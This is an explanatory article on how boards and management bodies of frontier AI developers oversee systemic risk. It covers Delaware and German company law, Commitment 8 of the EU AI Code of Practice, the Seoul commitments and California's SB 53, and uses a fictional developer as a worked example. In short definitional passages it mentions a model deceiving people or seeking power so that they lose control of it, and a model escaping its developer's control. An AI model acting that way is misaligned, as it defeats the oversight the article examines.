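# Board and management-body oversight of systemic risk at frontier AI developers

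## What is a board's oversight duty, and what is a management body?

Board oversight of systemic risk means that a company's directors check how its executives handle the dangers its AI models pose to society at large. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level. Several recent rules and proposals call for their boards to provide this oversight. One of the most detailed is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (hereafter the Code), which developers can sign to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The Code's requirements apply to a "management body", which is not quite the same as a board, and the difference affects who has to do what.

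### Overseeing and managing

Many American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware. Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires a corporation's business to be managed "by or under the direction of a board of directors". In a large company, nearly all the work is done under the board's direction rather than by the directors themselves. They choose, and can replace, the people who train models and negotiate contracts for data centres. Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide on a state government site, lists the company's long-term plans and strategies and the hiring and firing of its executive officers among the board's decisions.

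The duty to oversee risk is harder to define. According to the same guide, the duty of loyalty requires directors to make good-faith efforts to see that the company has policies for obeying the laws that apply to it, and to monitor whether senior managers follow them. Because the duty concerns legal compliance, a grave danger that no law yet covers falls less clearly within it, though a board is free to monitor that danger too. Whether anyone can enforce the duty in court is a separate question.

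A product launch shows roughly how overseeing differs from managing. Suppose a developer has finished training a model and wants to sell it. Managers decide which tests for dangerous abilities to run, run them, choose the safeguards and propose a launch date. The board oversees the managers by asking whether the tests were done, who checked the results, and whether the remaining risk is within limits the board has accepted. It doesn't usually test the model itself. If the answers are poor, the board can delay the launch or, as a last resort, replace the chief executive.

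Directors therefore depend on what other people tell them. Under section 141(e), Delaware law fully protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers, or on outside experts whom the company selected with reasonable care. Delaware Corporate Law adds that directors should review such information critically and not "accept it blindly". A director who sees only a short summary of a safety evaluation has limited ability to review it critically.

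### One board or two

A Delaware company has a single board, which can include both executives and outsiders. Lawyers call this a one-tier system. The outsiders, or non-executive directors, have no management job in the company and do most of the overseeing. A chief executive who sits on the board takes part in overseeing their own work.

German law requires stock corporations to have two boards. The management board runs the company "on its own responsibility", according to section 76(1) in LawEuro's *Stock Corporation Act*, and the supervisory board oversees it. Under section 105 of the Act, in the English translation on the juris site, nobody may be a member of both. The supervisory board appoints the managers for terms of up to five years and can dismiss them early only for grave cause, such as gross dereliction of duty. Daimler Truck, a German manufacturer with this structure, describes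 it to investors as a strict division between the two boards.

The separation keeps the supervisory board at a distance from the business. It may not take over management, though it can require its own consent for certain types of transaction, and a listed company's supervisory board need meet only twice in each half of the year. To make up for this distance, the Act requires the management board to report at least once a year on business policy and at least once a quarter on how business is going. It must also report major transactions early enough, if possible, for the supervisory board to give its view before they go ahead. Any single member of the supervisory board can also demand a report to the whole board on the company's affairs. Delaware's statute has no comparable timetable in its provisions on boards and officers, so a Delaware board has to arrange its own flow of information.

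### What the Code means by a management body

The Code's glossary defines a management body by its functions, as a corporate organ appointed under national law. In its executive function, it sets strategy and runs the company. In its supervisory function, it oversees and monitors the decisions of those who do so. National law determines who its members are. The Code uses this definition because an EU rule that referred only to "the board" would be ambiguous in Germany and would miss some of the people who run companies elsewhere.

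A German stock corporation fits this easily if one treats its two boards together as the management body. The management board has the executive function, the supervisory board has the supervisory function, and no one sits on both. But none of the best-known frontier developers takes this form.

Anthropic is more typical. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, names its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a member of the board and its president, Daniela Amodei, as the board's chairperson. When Chris Liddell joined the board in February 2026, Anthropic listed six directors, and these two were the only executives. Palazzolo's company profile for the news site The Information, last updated in May 2026, listed seven, again with two executives. The supervisory function lies mainly with the five directors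 who hold no management post, but the president, who chairs the board, is also one of the managers it oversees.

The definition becomes hard to apply to the executive function. Palazzolo's profile put the company's staff at around 3,000, and two people do not run a company of that size by themselves. Other senior executives who are not directors work under them, which raises the question of whether those officers belong to the management body.

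There is a respectable case for saying no, because the definition requires a corporate organ and Delaware law puts the board in charge of a company. Officers are individuals with titles. Section 142 of the Delaware Code leaves their duties and how they are chosen to the bylaws or the board, and even a committee of the board may contain only directors. On this reading, the executive function at Anthropic consists of only two people.

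Officers arguably count as the management body in its executive function because they run the company day to day, which is what that function consists of. They too hold their posts under national law, since section 142 is part of the same statute. This reading better matches how companies operate, but it stretches the word "organ" to cover a group of officers who need never meet or vote as one. The Code's definition does not clearly settle the question. A Delaware company that signs would do well to write down which reading it has adopted, because the Code divides responsibility for systemic risk partly according to the two functions.

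When a lab is part of a larger group, it also matters which company's management body counts. Google DeepMind, for example, is the AI lab of Google, which belongs to Alphabet, a listed company. If a hypothetical lab of this kind were a wholly owned Delaware subsidiary and signed the Code in its own name, the definition, read literally, would point to the subsidiary's own board. But under section 141(k), the holders of a majority of shares can ordinarily remove any director, or the entire board, without giving a reason, and the parent would hold all the shares. The subsidiary's directors could supervise the lab's managers, but they would be badly placed to resist the parent, which may set the lab's budgets and launch dates.

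If the parent signs instead, the board with the real power is responsible, but it oversees a large group in which the AI lab is one business among several, and it must divide its time between systemic risk and other matters. German law partly addresses this through information rights. A parent company's management board must cover subsidiaries in its regular reports, and the supervisory board can ask at any time about events at an affiliate that could significantly affect the parent's economic situation. These rights would help a parent's overseers learn what a lab was doing, but would not settle which company's organ the Code means.

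### Systemic risk

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act sets three conditions for systemic risk. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the sequence of businesses that build products on a model and supply them to customers. For example, a fault in one widely used model can appear in thousands of products whose makers did not cause it.

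The Code names four such risks, which its signatories always have to consider. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), a project that collects test results on models from nine developers, describes them along these lines:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk: a model makes such weapons easier to build or obtain, or makes an attack with them more damaging.
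- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model, for instance because it deceives them or seeks power.
- Cyber offence: a model puts attacks within reach that were once too sophisticated or too large to mount, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: a model shifts the beliefs or behaviour of whole populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, without their noticing.

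These are headings, and turning one into a fact that a board could act on takes a good deal of work. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) points out that the Code does not specify which of a model's abilities and tendencies lead to which risk, so the paper's research team had to construct the links through structured discussion. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, the team started from a model's knowledge of those fields, then added a tendency to use its abilities destructively and a tendency to disregard legal or ethical limits. Another team might draw the links differently. A director who hears that cyber risk is "acceptable" is therefore hearing a conclusion that rests on a series of other people's judgements.

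Boards mostly deal with risk to the company. A failed product or a fraud costs money to the shareholders, to whom the directors answer. Company law largely follows this pattern. The duties in Delaware Corporate Law's guide are owed to the corporation and its stockholders, and Section 91 of the German Act requires a system for monitoring developments that threaten the company's existence. Most of the harm from systemic risk would fall on people who own no shares and have no say in electing directors, and some of it might never appear in the company's accounts.

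Under Delaware's business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a board's decision, even if it later proves unwise, so long as the board acted with due care and in good faith and most of the directors had no conflicting interest. The state's guide gives a related reason for judging directors' care leniently, which is that rational stockholders would not want directors to fear taking honest but unavoidable risks. That argument is sensible when the people who hope to gain from a risk also bear the loss, but it is much weaker when the loss could fall on others, such as the victims of a biological attack.

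Anthropic is a partial exception because it is a public benefit corporation. According to its registration statement, it must balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors of such a company must consider outsiders' interests, but they can largely use their own judgement about how much weight to give them when interests conflict.

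Some of the harm may also be impossible to undo. Schuett (2023) notes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, that it is difficult to stop a model from causing harm once it is in use, and that frontier models can proliferate rapidly. A company can recall a car, but it cannot retrieve every copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, once it has published them. Boards often correct course after a loss, which is little use when the first serious loss may be a catastrophe. Schuett also notes that some writers think these dangers are overblown, or at least low at present, so directors have to decide what to do while that disagreement lasts.

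Meanwhile, commercial pressure favours speed. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing, interprets Anthropic's core plan as using AI to improve AI, and reports the company's position that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. The commentary puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. A company with commitments of that size needs large revenues from its models, and a board that holds back a release puts some of that revenue at risk.

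### The three lines model

Companies commonly organise risk work with the three lines model, a framework from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) summarises the current version. The first line is the managers who own risks and handle them from day to day; at an AI developer these would include the people who build and release models. The second line is risk specialists who support, monitor and challenge those managers. The third line is internal audit, which gives independent assurance, meaning that it judges whether the other two lines are doing their work adequately, and takes no management decisions. All three work under the board, and when the IIA revised the model in July 2026 it made boards the primary audience, according to its *Statements of Position*. Schuett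 explains that internal audit reports directly to the board, usually through the board's audit committee, so that its findings do not have to pass through the executives whose work it examines. Most listed companies have adopted the model, though it has critics. Schuett complains that frontier AI developers do not seem to follow established practice in governing risk.

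## What does the EU Code of Practice ask of a developer's management body?

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) deals with company leadership mainly in Commitment 8, a section of less than three pages on who manages systemic risk and who checks on them. Signatories, the developers that have signed the Code, promise to define clearly who is responsible for what, give those people the resources they need, and promote a healthy risk culture. The most specific passage describes an arrangement of committees and executives that a company can adopt to be confident of complying, though it may comply in other ways.

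### A voluntary code

Signing the Code is voluntary. The AI Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, and the Code is one way to show that they do so. A company that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, while signatories can expect more trust from the Commission because they are open about their methods. However, the Code's objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

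Commitment 8 of the Code rests on Article 55(1) of the AI Act, which requires providers to evaluate their models, deal with systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure, but does not mention boards or committees. A developer that has not signed the Code therefore has no duty under that article to set up a risk committee, provided it can show that it handles systemic risk adequately without one.

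Euronews (2025) reported in August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had already refused, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories, including Anthropic, plus xAI for that chapter only. The Commission cautions that new signatures can take time to appear. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

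In practice, Commitment 8 matters for perhaps half a dozen companies, including most of the best-known Western developers. The Code has many more signatories, but many of them are small firms, and the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the commitment, is relevant only to providers of the most advanced models. Companies with no plans to build such a model may still sign the chapter.

### Four responsibilities, five levels

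Measure 8.1 is the core of the commitment. It requires signatories to define four responsibilities:

- Oversight: overseeing the company's processes and measures for assessing and mitigating systemic risk.
- Ownership: managing the risks themselves, which includes running those processes and measures and handling the response to serious incidents.
- Support and monitoring: helping with the processes and measures and keeping watch over them.
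- Assurance: giving the overseers an internal and, as appropriate, an external judgement on whether the processes and measures are adequate.

Ownership, monitoring and assurance correspond to the first, second and third lines of the three lines model.

The company then has to spread the four responsibilities across five levels of its organisation. The top level is the management body in its supervisory function, or another suitable and independent body, such as a council or board. The next two levels are the executive function and the relevant operational teams. The last two are internal assurance providers, such as an internal audit department, and external ones, such as outside auditors. Under Measure 8.1, a signatory may assign the responsibilities to these levels in whatever way suits its governance structure and its complexity.

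The two assurance levels apply only "if available". Every signatory must make someone responsible for internal assurance, but the basic requirement doesn't oblige it to have an internal audit department, so a company without one has to find somebody else to do the checking.

Signatories must also describe how they allocate responsibility for systemic risk in their safety framework, the written policy on how a developer assesses and limits severe risks. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models, receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its approval. The public may see only a summary, or in some cases nothing.

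### The presumption of fulfilment

A company that wants more certainty can meet four preset conditions, one for each responsibility, and Measure 8.1 then counts as fulfilled. The conditions are lighter for small and medium-sized enterprises (fewer than 250 staff in EU usage) and for small mid-caps, the next size up.

| Responsibility | Who must hold it | Lighter terms for small and mid-sized firms |
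|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A specific committee of the management body in its supervisory function, such as a risk or audit committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies | One member of the supervisory function may have primary responsibility |
| Ownership | Members of the executive function who also run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or head of product; they assign narrower responsibilities to operational managers | None |
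| Support and monitoring | At least one member of the executive function, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research, product development or other core business that may create the risk | At least one member of the executive function has the task |
| Assurance | A relevant party, such as the head of internal audit, with the support of an internal audit function or its equivalent, and external assurance as appropriate | The supervisory function itself periodically assesses the processes and measures |

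The conditions for ownership and for monitoring call for people in opposite positions, and both make sense. An executive who gains from a fast release should also answer for the danger it creates, since they could otherwise treat safety as another department's problem. But the same executive has a motive to interpret an ambiguous test result generously. The monitoring condition therefore requires a second senior person with no responsibility for research or products. That person's task includes conducting the risk assessments, so the people whose models are being assessed do not have the final say. This separation may be hard to achieve at a developer where most of the staff who know how to test a model for dangerous abilities work in research.

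The monitoring term for smaller firms does not repeat the ban on the risk monitor running research. If this term replaces the ordinary condition, as seems likely, a founder who leads research can also monitor its risks. The lighter terms depend on the size of the company rather than the danger of its model, and a small team with enough computing power could build a very capable model.

A company that misses any of the four conditions loses the presumption for all of Measure 8.1, including the parts it got right. It may still comply with the Code, but it must show in some other way that its arrangement meets the basic requirement.

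### What the wording leaves open

Under Commitment 8, overseers look at processes and measures but do not have to consider any particular release. A committee could check once a year that the company has a sound procedure for testing models and never see the results for the model about to go on sale. But it may also ask about a safeguard on one model, since that safeguard is a "measure" too.

Commitment 4 requires signatories to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before proceeding, but does not assign the decision to the board or anyone else. Signatories must use the Model Report to explain to the AI Office why a model's systemic risks are acceptable and how they decided to proceed, so the Office should at least learn who made the decision.

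The opening words of the presumption are also unclear. They require signatories to meet the four conditions "as appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models". A company might read this as permission to relax a condition when its models pose modest risks. The Code's recital on proportionality gives that reading some support, because it ties the degree of scrutiny to the size of the risk. The phrase could also require more of a company with especially dangerous models, such as a risk officer with no other job. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, without reference to cost or convenience. The dispute hardly matters for a frontier developer, which would struggle to argue that the conditions are too strict for it, because the chapter exists to address models like its own.

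The meaning of "independent" is a bigger problem. The Code allows a "suitable independent body" to oversee systemic risk in place of the board's outside directors, but Samwald and colleagues define only the longer term "independent external". A person or organisation meets that definition if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. A council of employees could not meet that standard. But the drafters left out "external" here, which suggests that they intended a less strict standard, though it is unclear how much less strict. A council whose members the chief executive appoints and can dismiss would be independent only in a very weak sense, and the Code's instruction to interpret its terms in light of their purpose counts against accepting it.

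The conditions also help clarify whether a management body's executive function includes senior officers who are not directors, which the definition leaves open. The Code's examples of people in that function are a head of research, a head of product, a chief risk officer and a "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework". People with these titles often have no seat on the board. If only directors counted, Anthropic would have to find both a risk owner and a separate monitor among its two executive directors. The broader reading, which includes senior officers, is therefore more convincing for the purposes of Commitment 8.

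### An invented developer

Larkfield is a fictional Delaware company that has signed the Code. It has 2,000 staff and seven directors, two of whom are executives. Its head of research runs model training and monitors systemic risk. The full board discusses that risk twice a year and has no committee for it. A small internal audit team checks the company's accounts and reports to the finance chief.

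Larkfield does not meet the oversight condition, which requires a specific committee of the supervisory function. Its full board includes two of the executives whose work the overseers must review. The Code gives a "board" as an example of a suitable independent body, but in context the word refers to a body other than the company's own directors, and a board that includes the chief executive is hardly independent of management. A committee of three outside directors with a written remit would meet the condition.

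Larkfield does better on risk ownership. The head of research runs an activity that creates the risk, and so fits the condition's description as long as officers count as part of the executive function. Larkfield would still have to show that the managers of particular research areas have their own defined responsibilities. If its product teams make choices that add to the risk, the head of product should be an owner too.

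The monitoring arrangement fails because the head of research cannot also be the monitor. A safety researcher two levels down could not do the job either, since the monitor must belong to the executive function. Larkfield needs another senior executive, who could be its existing general counsel if they had no responsibility for research or products and had enough expert staff to carry out the assessments.

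Larkfield has auditors but has never asked them to look at systemic risk. To get assurance, it could extend their remit, hire people who understand model testing, and have the team report its findings to the new committee. The team could even stay under the finance chief, because the Code's final text does not expressly require internal auditors to be independent of the executives.

Larkfield has missed three of the four conditions, so it cannot rely on the presumption, but that does not by itself mean it has broken Measure 8.1. Oversight by the full board could satisfy the basic requirement, at least if the five outside directors lead it. The head of research's double role is harder to defend. The basic requirement does not ban it, but someone monitoring their own work adds very little, and Larkfield would struggle to explain why a company of its size could not find a second person. Every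 signatory must define responsibility for assurance, and Larkfield has not, so it has clearly breached the measure on that point.

With 60 staff, Larkfield would need to change much less. It could name one outside director as primarily responsible for oversight, leave the monitoring with the head of research, and have its outside directors approve the periodic assessment of its safety framework. The Code requires that assessment at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and sooner if the company has reason to think its framework or its adherence to it has materially weakened.

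### Resources and culture

Measure 8.2 requires signatories to ensure that their management bodies oversee the allocation of resources to the people who hold the four responsibilities. These resources include staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. The need for computing power is particular to AI. Thorough testing of a large model uses the same scarce chips that the company could use to train the next model or serve paying customers, so a safety team without computing time can achieve little, even if it has plenty of staff.

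Executives can set these budgets, and the management body then checks that they are appropriate for the risks. The measure sets no minimum, such as a share of computing power or a ratio of risk staff to researchers. To apply the measure, a director could ask how much computing time the evaluation team requested for the last model, how much it got, and which tests it dropped because of any shortfall.

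Under Measure 8.1, a company may assign oversight of its risk processes to an independent council, but its management body must still oversee the resources, including the council's own. Since oversight is one of the four responsibilities, the company must also give the overseers adequate information.

Under Measure 8.3, signatories must promote a healthy culture and take steps to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risk take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to it. The Code gives seven example indicators of this. The first is that leadership sets the tone, for instance by clearly communicating the safety framework to staff. Others include room to challenge decisions, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, anonymous surveys in which staff report that they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who take well-founded concerns about systemic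 risk to the authorities.

This is the least strict part of Commitment 8. The indicators are examples, so a company can point to some and ignore others. The Code does not define "leadership", so an all-staff email from the chief executive about the framework would match the example of setting the tone from the top, even if the board had never discussed it. The survey is more useful to directors because it gives them evidence about the company that does not come from the executives alone.

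### How the wording changed

The Code went through three drafts before the final text of July 2025. The first, in November 2024, had only a few lines on this subject. It asked for responsibility and resources at executive and board level, and gave a risk committee as one example of board oversight.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published on 19 December 2024, was much more detailed. It replaced "board" with "management body" to suit companies with different structures, including those that do not clearly separate the board from executives. The drafters attributed the term to Article 41 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. EU banking law also uses the term, but Commitment 8 does not refer to that law, so the rules for risk committees at banks are at most an analogy.

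The second draft gave most of its detail as "potential" performance indicators. Under these, larger companies would appoint a chief risk officer or equivalent and have a group of overseers, such as a risk or audit committee. An internal audit function would report directly to the overseers, who would also receive at least everything the company documented for the AI Office or national authorities. Under a separate commitment, companies would assess their frameworks every six months and report the results to the supervisory function.

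In March 2025 the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) dropped the indicators and introduced the four responsibilities, the five levels and the presumption. A company could qualify for the presumption by meeting four conditions much like the final ones, or by following any one of several existing frameworks, including the three lines model and part of the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST. This draft was also the first to bar the monitoring executive from running research or product development. Overseers were to receive each assessment of the safety framework within five business days of its completion.

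The final text made the presumption harder to obtain by removing the option of using existing frameworks. A company can no longer qualify for it by following a few paragraphs of a general standard. A recital still recognises that signatories may be able to rely on international standards, but only to the extent that these cover the same matters. The final text also added incident response to the owners' duties and risk assessment to the monitor's.

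Most of the other changes loosened the requirements:

- Under the third draft, only a committee of the supervisory function could satisfy the oversight condition. The final version also accepts "suitable independent bodies".
- The third draft required internal audit to be organisationally independent of the executives and to follow industry best practice, such as the global standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors. In the final version, internal assurance activities need only be "appropriate".
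- The deadline for sending assessments to the overseers disappeared. So did the second draft's minimum list of information for them.
- The third draft contained a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who inform the authorities about systemic risks. The Code now treats this as one example of a healthy culture, although EU whistleblower law continues to apply independently.

The loss of the audit rule is the most serious of these. Under the final text, the overseers still receive assurance, but auditors whose pay and promotion depend on the executives they check have reason to soften their findings. A board has few other ways to test what executives tell it. Measure 8.3 mentions sufficient independence for staff who assess and mitigate risk, but only as an example.

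A smaller change between the third draft and the final text was to the subject of oversight, which went from the company's risk assessment and mitigation "activities" to its "processes and measures". "Activities" more naturally covered the assessment of a single model, while the new wording suggests the company's risk management system as a whole. Nobody seems to have explained the change, and it may have been made only to keep terms consistent.

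Risk culture is the only area where the obligation clearly became firmer. The second draft encouraged companies to promote a healthy risk culture, and from the third draft onwards the text commits them to doing so. At the same time, the drafters dropped an explicit suggestion to reward cautious behaviour.

### Does the Code dictate how companies organise themselves?

Some commenters on the second draft found the commitment on responsibilities too prescriptive. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs replied that part of this concern came from a misunderstanding, because some readers had thought the performance indicators were compulsory. The chairs said they had now stated the overall goal and described specific but not exclusive ways to meet it, including through existing standards. They said they had also made clear that councils and other boards could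 play the supervisory role where appropriate.

The reply correctly describes what the text requires. No signatory has to appoint a chief risk officer or form a risk committee, and the basic requirement defers to each company's structure. In practice, the text is less neutral, because a company that meets the four conditions knows it satisfies the requirement, while one with its own arrangement has to persuade a regulator that the arrangement is suitable. Cautious lawyers will tend to recommend meeting the four conditions. The reply also relied on existing standards as an alternative, but the final text removed that alternative from Measure 8.1. The drafters partly made up for this by accepting independent bodies for oversight.

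There is a good argument for accepting some pressure of this kind. Under the chairs' drafting principles in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, measures should be specific and providers should clearly understand how to meet them. A commitment merely to allocate responsibility sensibly would give companies little guidance and the AI Office little to check. Separating monitoring from research is also a modest demand on a company with thousands of employees. The objection is stronger against the committee requirement, because a small board whose outside directors all follow systemic risk closely may oversee it better than a committee that meets twice a year.

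Providers also argued that frequent assessments of the safety framework would take up time without improving safety much, and asked for assessments after material changes instead of at fixed intervals. In response, the chairs replaced the six-monthly cycle with one of 12 months, or sooner after a material change. The third draft also dropped the check on whether a company had followed its own framework in the past. The final text restored that check, which now covers any non-adherence since the last assessment and the reasons for it. Overseers would find this information hard to obtain otherwise.

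### Guidance since the Code appeared

On 28 October 2026, about 15 months after the Code's final text appeared, the European Commission's department for digital policy published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret Commitment 8. The report covers all three measures but concentrates on Measure 8.1, because that measure most needs clarification. It analyses the ordinary meaning of the words, their context in related law and their purpose, and draws on best practice in other safety-critical industries. It ends with priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

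Its recommendations do not amend the Code, but a signatory would be unwise to ignore them. The analysis applies two principles of EU law: proportionality, which limits burdens to what a goal requires, and *effet utile*, which holds that a provision should have practical effect. *Effet utile* makes it difficult to defend an arrangement that matches the wording of Measure 8.1 but leaves nobody able to challenge the head of research. Signatories have also agreed to interpret the chapter in line with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that works on applying the Code consistently.

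The AI Office has begun to enforce the Act. Its powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation so that they can show the AI Office, on request, that they have adhered to the Code. A board that discusses systemic risk should therefore expect that the AI Office may ask for a record of the board's decisions.

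## What do the Seoul commitments and other frontier AI rules ask of boards?

Outside the EU, the main rules for frontier AI developers place very few demands on boards. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises that companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Two later state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, turned some of these promises into legal duties. Of the three texts, only the California law mentions directors. It requires companies to share certain staff complaints with directors but does not specify how directors must respond.

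### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 companies that had agreed to them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported.

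The full text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), groups eight numbered promises under three outcomes. Under the first, companies promise to assess their models' risks, set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and explain how they will stay below them. "In the extreme", they will not develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. The third outcome concerns openness towards governments and the public.

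The second outcome, accountability, takes up a single paragraph. Companies promise to develop and continuously review "internal accountability and governance frameworks" and to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to carry out their promises on risk. The text never mentions boards, directors or executives. The government's press release refers to "accountable governance structures", which is no more specific.

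A company could therefore keep the accountability promise by giving the whole job to a safety team several levels below the board. This freedom matters most for the promise to abandon a model that is too dangerous. The commitments require companies to set out "explicit processes" for models that reach a threshold, but let each company choose who decides. Abandoning a model after paying to train it is one of the most serious decisions a developer can face, and a chief executive under commercial pressure may be the wrong person to make it alone.

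The transparency commitment partly makes up for this because it also covers the accountability paragraph, so signatories should tell the public how they have assigned responsibility. They can withhold information if releasing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. A plain description of what the board does would rarely fall under that exception.

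### What the commitments led to

Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and many did. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025, out of the twenty that had made the commitments by then. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also counted twelve.

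The Seoul commitments did not prompt all twelve policies. According to METR, several companies began publishing such policies voluntarily in September 2023, and OpenAI's head of global affairs said at the summit that her company had adopted its Preparedness Framework the year before. The commitments probably had more effect on companies that had no policy yet, though METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, names six signatories that had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The commitments contain no penalty for missing the deadline.

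In December 2024 DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strikingly close to the Seoul commitments in language and content. The signatories promise to build organisational structures that promote the security of frontier systems. As Carnegie describes it, that promise is about as general as Seoul's accountability paragraph.

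### California: publish your governance practices

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, opens with findings that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The governor approved the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026.

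AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the full text. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. It deals with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

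- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to a crime such as murder or theft, by a model acting without meaningful human oversight;
- a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

This definition of catastrophic risk is narrower than the EU's definition of systemic risk because it leaves out the manipulation of whole populations. The law also states that a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage, so a collapse in the company's own share price has no bearing on whether a risk is catastrophic.

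A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. The ninth is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes", but the law doesn't specify those practices. Another is how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The law doesn't specify who does this review either. The company must review the framework at least once a year, but the board need not approve it.

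Larkfield, the fictional developer that missed three of the Code's four conditions, would find it much easier to comply with California's SB 53, assuming it is large enough for the law to apply. Its framework could state that the head of research makes sure staff follow the rules and that the full board discusses catastrophic risk twice a year. Those are internal governance practices, even if weak ones. SB 53 does not require a board committee or prohibit the head of research from monitoring their own work.

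A state has reasons not to prescribe directors' duties itself. American courts generally leave the powers and duties of directors to the law of the state where a company is incorporated, which for many developers is Delaware. A disclosure rule avoids that difficulty and also suits companies with very different structures, such as a lab that belongs to a large listed group.

The commitments a company writes into its framework become binding under California's law, because failing to comply with its own framework is a violation. Suppose Larkfield's framework promised that a committee of outside directors would review every new frontier model before release. If managers released one without that review, California's attorney general could seek a penalty. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company is implementing its framework, unless the company made them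 in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. Claiming board oversight that did not take place could therefore be a violation too.

A precise promise about the board carries more legal risk than a vague one, so cautious lawyers have a reason to keep the passage on governance short. The law partly limits this, because a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. A developer that has already given its board a role would find it hard to remove that role quietly, if the removal counts as material.

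SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, and tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. SB 53 does not require developers to give their directors the same documents, so a state agency could receive a risk summary that the outside directors have never seen, although a board can easily prevent this by asking for copies.

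### California: the anonymous channel

Only one duty in SB 53 concerns directors. At least once each quarter, a large frontier developer must share whistleblower reports and its responses with its "officers and directors". This duty is in the Act's whistleblower rules, which became part of California's Labor Code. The rules require the developer to provide a reasonable internal process for employees to report anonymously if they believe in good faith that its activities present a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the Act. The developer must then update the employee every month on its investigation and any action taken.

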